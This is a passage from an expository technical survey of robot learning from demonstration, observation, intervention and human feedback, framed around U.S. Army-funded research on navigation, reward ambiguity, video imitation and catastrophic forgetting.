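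A weighted sum also cannot express every aim. It can penalise open ground, but it cannot represent a rule that open ground is acceptable only in fog unless an engineer adds a suitable feature. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) replaced the sum with a neural network, which can learn such combinations. Later researchers extended such learned cost maps to a legged robot, according to *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023). Wigness and colleagues accepted that more flexible reward functions perform better but rejected them because they need more demonstrations.

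### Learning which ground an operator prefers

An operator can also state a preference directly. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) describes STERLING, a method in which a robot learns to tell kinds of ground apart and a person then ranks them.

The robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, walked over eight kinds of ground while recording camera images, body motion, joint movements and foot contacts. A training program grouped patches of ground that looked and felt alike, without using names such as "grass" or "mulch". The operator then saw examples from each group and ranked the groups, and a small network turned that ranking into penalties for the route planner.

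Karnan counted a trial as a failure if the robot missed its goal or stepped on any ground that ranked lower than the ground the operator had used on the same journey. STERLING succeeded in all five trials of each of seven tests. A planner that considered only obstacles failed every trial in six of those tests. On a 3-mile trail, an operator walked behind the robot and had to intervene twice.

In one of the test areas, the operator changed the ranking and the robot changed its route without having to relearn the terrain. But Karnan notes that a ranking does not determine the actual costs. An operator who ranks pavement above grass has not said whether avoiding the grass is worth a detour of 10 metres or 200. STERLING also assumes flat ground, and the robot must walk on each kind of terrain to learn about it, which may be unsafe.

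An extension called PATERN uses the feel of the ground underfoot to rank terrain that the operator has never ranked. If a pebble path feels like concrete, it gets concrete's rank. In one night-time test, PATERN raised the share of the robot's path that matched the operator's preferences from 72% to 98%. Karnan concedes that nobody can know the operator's true preference without asking. Feel would be a poor guide for a soldier trying to stay hidden, because two paths can feel the same when the enemy can see only one.

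In *Learning Autonomy*, Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025) returned to demonstrations and reported a planner that needs only 5 to 10 minutes of driving. At each moment, the planner evaluates 21 possible arcs ahead of the vehicle. It measures how much of each arc crosses mud, rock, water or impassable ground, and how close the arc ends to the planned route. A neural network learns to predict from these features which arc the driver chose. This is behavioural cloning on a short list of features, because the method never infers a reward function.

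The training drive lasted about five minutes and included ten encounters with difficult ground. The intended order of preference was mud, rock, water and then impassable ground, and whenever the driver had to choose between two kinds, they were next to each other in that order. The planner followed the order in all seven new situations, including some that required a choice between kinds the driver had never had to compare. Nagariya and colleagues refer to "real-world demonstrations" in their abstract, but both the driving and the tests took place in a simulator, which also labelled the terrain in the camera images. They leave trials on a real vehicle to future work.

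### Why the demonstrations do not settle the goal

A training program can always find more than one goal that explains the same driving. This problem has been known since the first algorithms in the field, and Ng and Russell (2000) treated it as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the simplest case, the reward function is zero everywhere, so every path, including the soldier's, is equally good. More data cannot remove the problem in general. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward function may remain undetermined even with perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour.

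The maximum-entropy formula rules out an answer in which every weight is zero when the soldier favours some paths over others. Zero weights make all paths equally probable, so weights that favour the soldier's choices fit the demonstration better. But the formula cannot distinguish between two aims that always coincide on the training ground.

Suppose the sun and an enemy lookout are both to the south of a training village. The north side of a long wall is shaded and hidden from the lookout, while the open square is sunlit and in full view. On every drive, the soldier takes the longer route along the north side of the wall.

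Two sets of weights both subtract 1 point for every 100 metres travelled. The "shade" weights also subtract 1 point for every 100 metres in sunlight, regardless of the lookout's view. The "concealment" weights instead subtract that additional point for every 100 metres in the lookout's view, regardless of sunlight. In the new town, the sun is still in the south but the lookout is to the north.

| Route | Length | In sunlight | In view | Score: shade | Score: concealment |
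|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training village, along the wall | 600 m | 0 m | 0 m | −6 | −6 |
| Training village, across the square | 400 m | 400 m | 400 m | −8 | −8 |
| New town, market street | 500 m | 0 m | 500 m | −5 | −10 |
| New town, river path | 500 m | 500 m | 0 m | −10 | −5 |

The wall route in the training village has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, under either set. Ten drives along the wall have a probability of about 0.28 under both. A thousand more drives in the village would still fit both sets equally well.

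In the new town, the shade weights assign a probability of 99.3% to the market street, and the concealment weights assign the same probability to the river path. If the soldier wanted to stay hidden but the robot learned to seek shade, the robot will go down the market street in front of the lookout.

Training would not break the tie. On every route in the village, the distance in sunlight equals the distance in view, so each training step changes the two weights by the same amount and preserves any initial difference between them. Wigness and colleagues started from random weights between −5 and 5, which is a reasonable choice for most purposes. In a case like this, though, those random starting weights could determine the route that a robot trained this way takes through the new town.

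Tests in the village would not reveal the mistake either. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a robot whose feature counts match the demonstrator's performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. In the village, then, a robot with the wrong goal still gets as much concealment as the soldier did. The guarantee does not extend to the new town, where the robot has no soldier's counts to match. DAgger would not help if the expert made all the corrections in the village, because the expert would approve the same routes under either goal.

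### Narrowing down the goal

As with causal confusion, the most direct remedy is a demonstration that separates shade from concealment. A single drive along the river path is about 148 times as probable under the concealment weights as under the shade weights, so it helps distinguish the two goals, which even a thousand drives along the wall could not do. But somebody has to suspect the confusion before arranging the drive, and a real village has many other pairs of features that might coincide.

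Drivers can make their demonstrations more informative without knowing which possible goals the robot can't tell apart. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) compared two kinds of demonstrator in a simulated grid world. An expert who just performed the task went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, which revealed little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who chose movements to teach the robot gave it a much more accurate estimate of the reward function. This gives armies a reason not to rely only on recordings of soldiers' normal driving. A soldier who knows that the robot is learning could deliberately take a few unusual routes.

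Engineers can also ask the demonstrator. Asking "Were you avoiding the sun or the lookout?" would resolve the ambiguity in the example, and Karnan's ranking of terrain applies the same approach more systematically. The answer helps only if the robot has a feature that corresponds to it. If somebody had asked the Husky's driver about lookouts, the robot could not have used the answer, because its maps did not show what a lookout could see.

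Checking a robot's inferred goal afterwards is harder than asking about the goal beforehand. Karnan describes a proposal by Brown and colleagues for a "driver's test", a small set of questions that would show whether a system shares a person's values. An exact test would require examining the robot's choices in every possible situation, which is often impossible, so practical versions are approximate.

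If the robot has nobody to ask, it can keep several candidate goals and choose a route that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose the new town also has a 700-metre lane that is both shaded and hidden. The lane scores −7 under either set of weights. If the robot thinks the two goals are equally likely, the market street and the river path each have an expected score of −7.5, so the lane is the best choice. The robot drives 200 metres further but doesn't have to guess which goal is right.

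This caution can cause delays when time matters, and some towns have no such lane. The robot's candidate goals must also include the true goal, or something close to it. If the soldier had kept to the wall because the square was mined, and mines were not among the features the robot considered, it could weigh shade against concealment perfectly and still choose a mined lane.

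## Learning from watching, without a record of the actions

The Army's covert robot learned from drives in which a person controlled the robot itself. An ordinary video of a soldier doing a job holds much less information, because it is a series of images with no record of the actions. A video of someone loosening a bolt shows the hand turning and the bolt coming free, but not how hard the fingers squeezed. The soldier's hand also has different joints from the robot's gripper, and a camera at head height has a different view of a room from one near the floor.

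In imitation from observation, a robot learns a task by watching it, without a record of the actions. The robot has to keep what it learned and use it later, unlike a machine that mirrors a person's movements live. The method is attractive because data is easier to collect. Almost anyone can film a task, while recording a demonstration on a robot requires the robot and someone who can operate it.

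### The DARPA cooking videos

In January 2015, newspapers reported on military interest in the idea. DARPA's *Robots Learn to Perform Tasks by “Watching” YouTube Videos* (2015) said that robots at the University of Maryland had watched cooking videos and then performed the tasks "with high accuracy", without further human input or programming, though the underlying paper supports a narrower claim.

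*Robot Learning Manipulation Action Plans by “Watching” Unconstrained Videos* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that turns a short clip into a list of written commands. One neural network sorts each hand's grip into one of six types, such as a firm grip for a knife or a pinch for something small. Another identifies the objects from a list of 48.

The program infers the verb without recognising the movement. It checks which of ten cooking verbs most often links the names of the two objects in a large collection of English text. For a knife and a lemon, that verb is "cut". A small grammar then assembles the pieces into commands to grasp the knife with the left hand, grasp the lemon with the right, and cut the lemon with the knife.

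The researchers used 88 YouTube videos and set aside 12 clips for testing, each showing one typical kitchen action. The program correctly identified 79% of the objects, 91% of the grips and 83% of the actions. In 68% of the commands, every part was correct.

A robot needs every command in the list to be correct, but the published commands were all correct for only six of the 12 clips. The program had not been trained on tofu, so it mistook the tofu for a bowl and produced a command to cut the bowl. For a clip of tongs gripping chicken, it produced a command to cut chicken with chicken.

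Yang and colleagues report no trial on a physical robot. The University of Maryland did invite reporters to film its robots picking up utensils and pouring ingredients into a bowl (*Robots Learn to Use Kitchen Tools by Watching YouTube Videos*), so the robots could do something similar. But the published percentages measure the accuracy of a written plan. To carry out "grasp the knife", a robot needs a separate controller that can already move the arm and close the fingers, and it did not learn those movements from the videos. People had also labelled the objects in 49 of the videos, and the training set included 1,525 pictures of hands with labelled grips.

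Yiannis Aloimonos, one of the researchers, defended leaving out the movements. "Others have tried to copy the movements. Instead, we try to copy the goals," he said in the university's release. By "goals" he meant the steps of the task, which are simpler than the hidden preferences that inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer. Copying the steps gets around the difference between a person's body and a robot's. A robot with a suction cup on one arm and a gripper on the other can read "firm grip" and choose the suction cup.

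DARPA funded the work through a U.S. Army grant and suggested that it might eventually help with military repair and logistics. The Independent covered it under the headline *YouTube videos are teaching military robots of the future to cook*. Engadget's *DARPA's new tech lets robots learn from YouTube videos* (2015) was closer to the evidence, describing the research as in its "very early stages".

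### Working out the missing actions

The Maryland program did not extend to motor commands. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), Torabi, Warnell and Stone proposed a way for a robot to work out those commands itself. Garrett Warnell, who also worked on the Army's APPLD method, is at the Army Research Laboratory.

The method begins before any demonstration, with the robot trying random actions and recording the state before each action (s), the action (a), and the state after it (s′). The robot uses these records to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the probability of each action given the states before and after it, P(a | s, s′).

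Next, the robot receives a demonstration containing only states. For each pair of successive states, it uses the model to infer the action that most probably connects them. It then trains a policy on the states and inferred actions by ordinary behavioural cloning.

Suppose the village robot spends an afternoon driving at random in an empty yard and learns a model of how its commands move it. It learns, for example, that a certain steering command turns it two degrees to the left. If a demonstration later shows a two-degree left turn at the corner of a wall, the model fills in that command. This works even though the yard had no walls, because the model describes how the robot moves, whatever its task. The same model can therefore be used for many tasks, and the robot can do its random driving somewhere safe.

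Torabi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and ran each experiment 20 times. The robot needed 1,000 practice steps to learn the effects of its actions when balancing a pole, 2,000 for driving a car up a hill, 5,000 for reaching with an arm, and 500,000 for running on four legs. (At 50 steps a second, the last figure is nearly three hours of random flailing.)

They compared the method with others that were given a record of the demonstrator's actions. It balanced the pole as well as the expert did and ran almost as well as the best of the other methods, but it did worse on the hill. Two of the other methods practise after the demonstration and needed at least 40 times as many steps to reach the same performance.

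The researchers also let the robot practise after the demonstration. It ran its new policy, used the results to improve the inverse model, and then cloned again. This improved performance, probably because random movement seldom produces the states that a skilled runner passes through. But it required many more steps, between 600,000 and 9.7 million in the running task.

These experiments isolated the problem of missing actions. The demonstrations were exact lists of positions and joint angles from the simulator, so the learner did not have to interpret images, and the demonstrator was a trained policy with the same body as the learner.

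Even a perfect record of the states does not reveal every action. A robot pressed against a wall stays still whether its motor is pushing or switched off, so the model cannot infer which action the demonstrator took. Grip force is also hard to infer, because fingers closed gently around a detonator look much like fingers closed hard. The model also applies only where actions have the same effects as they did in training. If the robot trained on tarmac in the yard and the village is mud, the same turn needs a different command.

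### VOILA: following a phone video

The other difficulty is that the demonstrator's camera may see the route from a different viewpoint than the robot's. In *VOILA*, Karnan, Warnell and colleagues (2021) had a wheeled robot learn a route from a video that a person filmed while walking. Warnell was again affiliated with the Army Research Laboratory, which helped fund the group's research along with DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and Lockheed Martin.

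VOILA rewards the robot for seeing what the walker saw, and the robot finds its own actions by trial and error. The method does not recover the walker's actions, which would be useless to a robot on wheels.

The comparison uses keypoints, which are small distinctive details such as the corner of a door frame. Existing software finds them in two pictures and matches them even when the pictures come from different heights, distances or angles. The whole image may look quite different from the floor, but many of the same corners are still in it. Let d be the share of the keypoints in a video frame that the software also finds in the robot's view. After each move, the reward is

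r = F + V − 0.01 × (size of the steering command).

F is the value of d for the robot's new view and the video frame that matches it best, so it is high when the robot is somewhere on the demonstrated route. V measures progress. The program takes the frame that best matched the robot's old view and calculates how much closer the move has brought the robot to seeing the next frame in the video. The last term discourages jerky steering. If the robot crashes, or fewer than ten keypoints match, the robot receives −10 and the attempt ends.

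Suppose the robot's view best matches frame 40, and it can see 30% of the keypoints in frame 41. It drives forward and now sees 45% of them, and its new best match is 50%. F is 0.50 and V is about 0.15, for a reward of roughly 0.65. If it had turned towards the wall, it might have seen only 20% of frame 41's keypoints, with a best match of 25%. V would then be −0.10 and the reward about 0.15. Over many attempts, the robot learns to prefer moves like the first. It needs the video only during training.

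Karnan and colleagues first tested VOILA in a driving simulator, training it on two stretches of road and testing it on ten new ones. They compared it with GAIfO, an earlier method that trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrator from the learner and rewards the learner for passing as the demonstrator. When the demonstrator's camera was in a different position from the learner's, GAIfO failed on one of its own training roads and did not generalize to new ones, although it had ten times as much practice. VOILA followed the demonstration on all 12 roads.

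For the physical test, Karnan walked once around the corridors of an office building, holding a phone about four feet above the floor. The robot, a Clearpath Jackal, had its camera at 0.8 feet. It learned to patrol the same circuit after 60 minutes and 100 attempts, including the time a person spent returning it to the start after each one. With a video from the robot's own camera, it took 90 minutes and 120 attempts. (It would be odd for the harder case to be quicker, and Karnan's later dissertation gives the two results the other way round.)

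The researchers scored each path by its Hausdorff distance from the demonstrated one. This distance is the largest gap between any point on either path and the nearest point on the other.

| Path | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|
| Camera policy, trained on the phone video | 0.783 |
| Camera policy, trained on video from the robot's height | 0.665 |
| Laser-scanner policy, trained on video from the robot's height | 0.487 |
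| Deliberate zigzag along the corridor | 0.806 |
| Untrained policy, which soon crashed | 1.192 |

On this measure, the robot that learned from the phone video was barely closer to its demonstration than the deliberate zigzag was. The comparison is rough because the reference path for the phone video was a person's walk, while the other reference paths came from a conventional navigation program. The stronger evidence for VOILA is that the robot completed the circuit without hitting anything.

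It also did so after the researchers moved the chairs, bins and whiteboards. On another floor, with dimmer light and a different layout, the robot hit the walls in two places. Karnan's dissertation adds that this test used a policy trained on video from the robot's own height, which avoided the viewpoint problem.

A soldier could film a route through a village in a few minutes, but a robot using VOILA would then need an hour or more of practice on that route, with someone to fetch it after each crash. This practice is possible on a training ground but hardly so in a village the enemy is watching. As with the drives along the shaded wall, the video would not show why the soldier chose the route.

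### From human hands to robot hands

Recent research has moved from single videos to very large collections, in which most of the videos were filmed by people wearing head-mounted cameras while they worked with their hands. Engineers use these collections to train vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot actions. The engineers still have to supply the missing actions, which they do in two main ways.

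One approach is to train a network to create its own labels for the missing actions. It compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code, called a latent action, and a second network uses this code and the earlier frame to reconstruct the later one. A policy learns to predict these codes from human video, then learns which motor commands they correspond to from a smaller set of robot recordings. This resembles the inverse model of Torabi and colleagues, except that the robot does not explore on its own. The weakness is that a code can describe any change in the picture, including one caused by the camera wearer's head turning. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a latent-action method called LAPA, trained on human video, outperformed a comparable model trained on robot data.

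Tracking the hands is more direct. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used software to locate 21 points on each hand in 20,854 hours of first-person video. They expressed the wrist's movement relative to its starting position, which removed the effect of the camera wearer's head movements. They then calculated the finger positions that would make a robot hand with 22 movable joints match the human hand as closely as its joint limits allowed. This produced an estimated robot action for each moment of the video.

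The robot still needed data of its own. After training the model on the large collection, Zheng and colleagues trained it further on 344 tabletop tasks, using about 50 hours of data from people wearing tracking gloves and 4 hours of teleoperated robot movement. They then added 20 teleoperated demonstrations for rolling up a shirt and 100 for each of the other four test tasks, which included unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The full training raised the average success rate by 54% over a model trained without human video.

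Zheng and colleagues also report "one-shot" learning, with a success rate of up to 88% at folding shirts. A person gave the one demonstration by teleoperating the robot, so the robot did have a record of the actions. The demonstration also followed all the earlier training, which had included folding.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what human video can add. The researchers, from the company Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology, started with a model already trained on a wide range of robot recordings. For each task, they filmed people doing something that the robot's own recordings did not cover, then trained the model on equal parts of human video and related robot data.

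| Task | New element, shown only by people | Human video | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Unfamiliar home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Unfamiliar home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

The egg result is the most interesting. The robot could already put eggs in cartons, but did not sort them by colour. It learned to do so by watching people, much as a soldier who can already stack crates might learn which ones go on which lorry by watching others.

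The people in these videos repeated each task for hours and kept their hands in view of the camera, unlike people in a casual clip. The researchers found it too hard to estimate how far open a person's hand was while holding something, so the robot learned when to open and close its gripper entirely from robot data. The human video added almost nothing unless the model had already learned from sufficiently varied robot recordings.

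Human video is worth using because it is much faster to collect than robot data. *HubEgo-100K* cites an earlier project, EgoMimic, in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 an hour with a robot. A policy trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, while one trained on three hours of robot data scored 74. But in DexWild, another project the paper cites, performance fell when the proportion of human data was too high.

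The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes the field as moving towards learning mainly from human video, with robot data as a "thin alignment layer". Measured by hours of recording, the mix of data in Zheng's experiment fits that description. Some robot data is still necessary, however. *EgoVLA* (2025) states that its model, after learning from human video, cannot control a robot without further training on a moderate amount of robot data.

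*Motus2* (2026) gives an idea of how much each kind of training contributes. It tested models on five tasks for robot hands, including screwing in a light bulb, with 20 attempts at each task. All the models received the same final fine-tuning on the target robot. A model without human-video training failed every attempt. Training on human video raised the average success rate to 51%, and an additional stage of robot training raised it to 84%.

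Unfamiliar surroundings remain a problem even with more video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained a model on 50,000 hours of human video and then on robot data. The model succeeded in 92.08% of attempts on a simulated benchmark with tidy scenes, but in 68.88% when the test scenes varied at random. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, it scored 14.17%.

### Can a robot watch a soldier once and do the job?

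Researchers have separately demonstrated parts of the popular claim that a robot can watch a soldier do a job and then do it too. VOILA learned a route from one video, but it needed an hour or more of practice in the same corridors first. Kareer's robot learned a new sorting rule from five hours of video of people, using robot data for the rest of the task. The arm that learned a thousand tasks, each from one demonstration, relied on recorded hand movements, which a video of a soldier would not provide.

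A second model in *Open-HumanWAM*, trained on human and robot data together, may come closest to learning from a single viewing. On physical robots, it reportedly adjusted how it handled objects to meet new goals shown to it visually, without any change to its parameters. If so, it can take on new tasks without retraining, though meeting a goal it has been shown is easier than working out a whole job from watching someone.

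None of these results covers a job like placing a demolition charge in a damaged building after watching an engineer do it once. The robot would have to find its way in, recognise objects it had never handled, and judge forces that the video did not record. Aloimonos suggested in 2015 that autonomous robots could one day defuse bombs, and a robot that learned the order of the steps from video might give a human operator some help. The recent results on bottle caps and light bulbs make the handling more plausible than it was then, but they come from civilian laboratories, and the robots had practised those tasks or received robot demonstrations of them.

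The published military-backed work on learning from observation consists of written plans for kitchen tasks, simulated bodies and vehicles, and a small robot patrolling an office corridor. No public military result in this area goes beyond navigation and handling, and none involves a robot learning from video whom to target or when to use force.

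## Teaching and correcting a robot after it has been fielded

A unit that receives a trained robot will eventually want it to behave differently. The local river may be deeper than the one on the training ground, or the robot may crawl across open ground where it should hurry. A soldier who cannot program can change the robot's behavior in four ways, and U.S. Army researchers have published experiments on all of them.

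| What the soldier does | Signal that enters the robot | What changes inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Drives it through the task | Observations and actions for the whole task | The policy's parameters, or the settings of a conventional planner |
| Takes over when it errs | Observations and actions from the correction only | The same |
| Scores its behaviour | A number, or "good" and "bad" | A network that predicts the soldier's score for each possible action |
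| Answers its questions | Words | The robot's estimate of which object or place the soldier means |

The experiments covered games, driving, drone landing and sorting tools. None of them involved choosing targets or using force.

### Driving the robot through the task

In July 2020 the Army began a three-year project with the University of Texas at Austin on teaching robots tactical driving by teleoperation. Craig Lennon, an Army researcher, gave an example in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020). A robot can carry out the procedure for crossing a danger area but has never crossed a river with its present load. During rehearsal, a soldier finds a river in a friendly area and drives the loaded robot across, repeating the demonstration until the system can give assurance that it has learned to cross safely. The robot then crosses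 by itself on the mission. Lennon said robots might eventually learn this way in the field without returning to base for a check.

This was only a plan. The researchers intended to work in simulation for a year and move to a real vehicle, a Clearpath Warthog, by mid-2022. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) reports an experiment like those planned for the simulation stage. An expert drove a simulated Warthog through a village ten times, and a program inferred a reward function from the drives. The expert often crossed gravel, which the true reward function penalised heavily. A program that also had a formal description of the task did better than one that had only the drives. Such a description is useful when demonstrations are few or flawed, but the experiment does not show that a real robot can judge its own chances in moving water.

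Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, took a more cautious approach and got it working on a real Clearpath Jackal. They extended the Army's APPLD method, which keeps a conventional navigation planner and learns only its settings. The robot's action is

a = G(x; θ),

where G is the planner, x is the robot's situation, and θ is a list of eight settings, such as top speed and the distance to keep from obstacles. After a teleoperated drive, a program divides the recording into stretches that each contain one kind of driving, such as a narrow corridor or open floor. For each stretch it searches for the settings that bring the planner's commands closest to the driver's, which took about eight hours on a laptop. A classifier learns to recognise which stretch the robot's surroundings resemble and loads the matching settings.

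A soldier cannot teach such a robot a manoeuvre its planner cannot produce. The benefit is that the planner keeps checking for obstacles, although badly chosen settings could still make the robot drive too fast or too close to them.

### Taking over when it goes wrong

Most of a full demonstration shows the robot things it already does well. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) proposed teaching robots the way people teach each other. The teacher demonstrates the task, steps in while the pupil practises, and offers criticism once the pupil has nearly mastered it.

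In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) tested the first two stages on a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle. A person watched through the drone's camera and held down a joystick trigger to take control. The program added the data from these interventions to the earlier demonstrations and retrained the policy on all of it while the session continued.

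Unlike an expert labelling actions for DAgger, the person flies the drone out of trouble, sees the effect of each correction at once, and can prevent a crash.

Four people each trained policies from scratch with 4, 8, 12 or 20 practice flights. In the combined method, they demonstrated the task for the first half of the flights and intervened during the second. After 20 flights, the combined method landed the drone within half a metre of the platform's centre in 90.25% of test runs, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone, and used 37.79% fewer recorded samples. After eight flights, the success rates were 74.75% and 54.00%. Interventions alone produced the worst results because an untrained policy moves almost at random, leaving the person little to correct.

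The result fits the theory of compounding errors, since interventions provide examples of recovering from mistakes, which smooth demonstrations lack. But the study had only four participants, used hand-written software to locate the platform in the camera image, and required somebody to watch the drone all the time. Goecks and colleagues also expected difficulty fitting the training program onto the small computer a real drone can carry.

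Xiao and colleagues tried interventions on the Jackal. One researcher followed it through an obstacle course and corrected it in four places. It had failed to find a way forward in two and had been slow or jerky in the other two. Each time, the researcher drove the robot back to where the trouble began and recorded a short correction, which produced a separate set of planner settings. If the classifier was not confident that a place resembled one of the four, the robot used the manufacturer's settings.

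| Source of the settings | Time on the training course | Time on a new course |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 134.0 s | 109.2 s |
| Corrections of the two failures | 77.4 s | 71.0 s |
| All four corrections | 70.6 s | 59.0 s |
| Demonstration of the whole course | 78.0 s | 62.0 s |

These are averages of five runs, with a penalty time of 200 seconds for a robot that got stuck. The new course had similar obstacles in a different order, so it was a fairly easy test of how a robot handles unfamiliar ground.

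### Scoring its behaviour

Some tasks are easier to judge than to perform. Conant (2018), in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, gives the example of basketball fans, who can recognise a good three-point shot without being able to make one. Conant's Army article is about *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), in which people trained a program to play the Atari game *Bowling* by telling it how well it was doing.

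The person's score is a number h. A neural network Ĥ(s, a) learns to predict the score that the person would give to action a in situation s, and the program always takes the action with the highest prediction. People react late, so each score has to count towards something the program did a moment ago. Deep TAMER assigns it to actions from roughly the previous four seconds, leaving out the last fraction of a second. Training reduces

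w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where the weight w is zero for actions outside that period. The program also stores every score and trains on it repeatedly, because people give only about one score for every 25 steps of the game.

Nine people each trained a copy of the program for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 scores per session. After seven minutes, the copies' average result passed the trainers' average, and six of the nine finished better than their own trainers. Two standard reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time.

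The game has only four possible actions, and the researchers had already trained part of the network to compress its screen images. The program also looks only for the best immediate score, without planning ahead. A more serious weakness for a military robot is that it learns to do what the trainer approves of, and the trainer may miss something that matters. A soldier walking behind the village robot could praise it for keeping close to a wall in full view of an enemy lookout.

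Xiao later adapted scoring from the game to the Jackal. A network predicts the person's score for each available set of planner settings, and the robot uses the set with the highest prediction. This reduced the average time on a training course from 143.1 to 75.2 seconds, and on a new course from 150.5 to 83.9 seconds. With settings learned from interventions, the robot took 79.8 and 86.4 seconds, too small a difference to show which method is faster. A person who is nervous about driving a robot can therefore still teach it something, at least when the robot is learning which settings to use.

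### Answering its questions

A robot told to fetch the "sonic optimizer" can't do so if it doesn't know which object that is. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (2021), Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues studied how a robot should ask for clarification. They first had 22 people play a robot in a virtual spacecraft, sorting tools with invented names and typing questions to a "commander". Their 1,122 messages included 760 questions, according to *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (2021).

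The researchers then built a model that prefers the question expected to remove the most uncertainty. For an open question about a property, such as colour, the value is

U = −Σ P(φᵢ) log P(φᵢ),

where P(φᵢ) is the probability of each possible answer. If the tool is equally likely to be red, blue, green or yellow, "What colour is it?" is worth 2 bits of information, while "Is it red?" is worth only about 0.8. After each answer, the robot rules out the tools that do not match and asks again until one remains. The answers change what the robot knows about the object, but they leave its policy for moving and gripping alone, so a wrong answer should be easier to find and undo than a bad driving lesson.

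In the spacecraft, the model needed an average of 1.75 questions per instruction, compared with 1.72 for people and 2.75 for a simpler program that asked about unknown properties at random. The model's questions went to a program that always answered correctly, but soldiers under fire will not always do so.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army research enables robots to learn new concepts* (2021) describes a further demonstration in a virtual environment and plans for physical tests. In it, Felix Gervits said that background noise can garble a command and that a robot has trouble interpreting answers to open questions such as "What does the object look like?" The published tests also concern which object a soldier means. A robot that can ask about a tool's shape still cannot ask about its driver's reasons, such as whether the driver was avoiding the sun or the lookout.

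### New lessons can erase old ones

A neural network usually stores all its skills in the same parameters. When a soldier teaches it to cross a river, training changes those parameters to reduce the error on river crossings, and nothing in the calculation preserves its ability to cross a village. The loss of earlier skills through later training is called catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They taught π0.5, a vision-language-action model with about 2.7 billion parameters, five tasks one after another, using 500 teleoperated demonstrations for each. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so a robot that grasps a cup but fails to hang it up still earns points.

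| Task, in order of teaching | Model trained on this task alone | After all five, new data only | After all five, with some old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Hang up a cup | 97.5 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Press a button | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Fold a towel | 52.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| Push a box | 85.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

By the time the arm had learned to push a box, it could no longer hang up a cup at all. A pair of arms had a similar result on five tasks, averaging 38.3 when the researchers trained it on new data only.

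*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), partly funded by the Army Research Laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, reports that in simulated tests, two large pretrained models lost an average of 56 to 76 percentage points of their success rate on earlier tasks when they learned new ones without any old data. The models resisted forgetting when the researchers kept some of the old data. With only 2% of it, they lost about 10 to 20 points, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50.

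The same experiments showed that a forgotten skill may not be entirely gone. One of the large models regained its best performance on an old task after 6 to 11% of the original number of training steps. A workshop that still has the old recordings could use them to retrain the robot, but this is not much help to a soldier who discovers during a mission that it has forgotten how to cross a road.

### What it costs to keep old skills

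The last column of the table shows the effect of replay, which mixes stored demonstrations of earlier tasks into the training for each new one. Zhu and colleagues kept a store equal to a fifth of one task's demonstrations, divided equally among all the tasks learned so far. About one training batch in five came from this store. Replay raised the training for the five lessons from 20,000 steps to 24,000. A store a tenth of the size worked almost as well, but one a hundredth of the size lowered scores on earlier tasks by about 9 points.

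The proportion of replay must also be chosen carefully. When 5% of batches came from the store, scores on earlier tasks dropped by about 21 points. At 50%, the robot kept its old skills but learned new ones less well. In a longer series that alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, the robot lost some of its two-armed skills under the one-in-five rule, and the researchers had to increase the replay and weight it towards two-armed tasks. A soldier in the field could hardly be expected to make such adjustments.

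Replay also requires storing the old recordings, on the robot or elsewhere. If they are on the robot, an enemy who captures it may be able to use them to study how the unit moves.

Another remedy is to give each skill its own module, so that a new lesson cannot overwrite an old one. Xiao's intervention method does this on a small scale by keeping a separate set of planner settings for each correction. But the robot must still pick the right module. In 300 simulated courses, a version that had learned from only the two failures, and could not fall back on the manufacturer's settings, was 31% slower than the unmodified robot. If modules share nothing, learning one task also cannot improve performance on another. In Zhu's experiment, the model folded the towel much better after learning other tasks with replay (96) than when it learned towel-folding alone (52).

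A unit can also try each update on a test robot before fielding it. The test covers all the old tasks as well as the new one, and the update replaces the working version only if it passes. This would have revealed the lost cup-hanging skill before anyone relied on it. Testing delays each update, and the delay grows with the number of skills. At 20 trials per task, a robot with ten skills needs 200 trials for every update.

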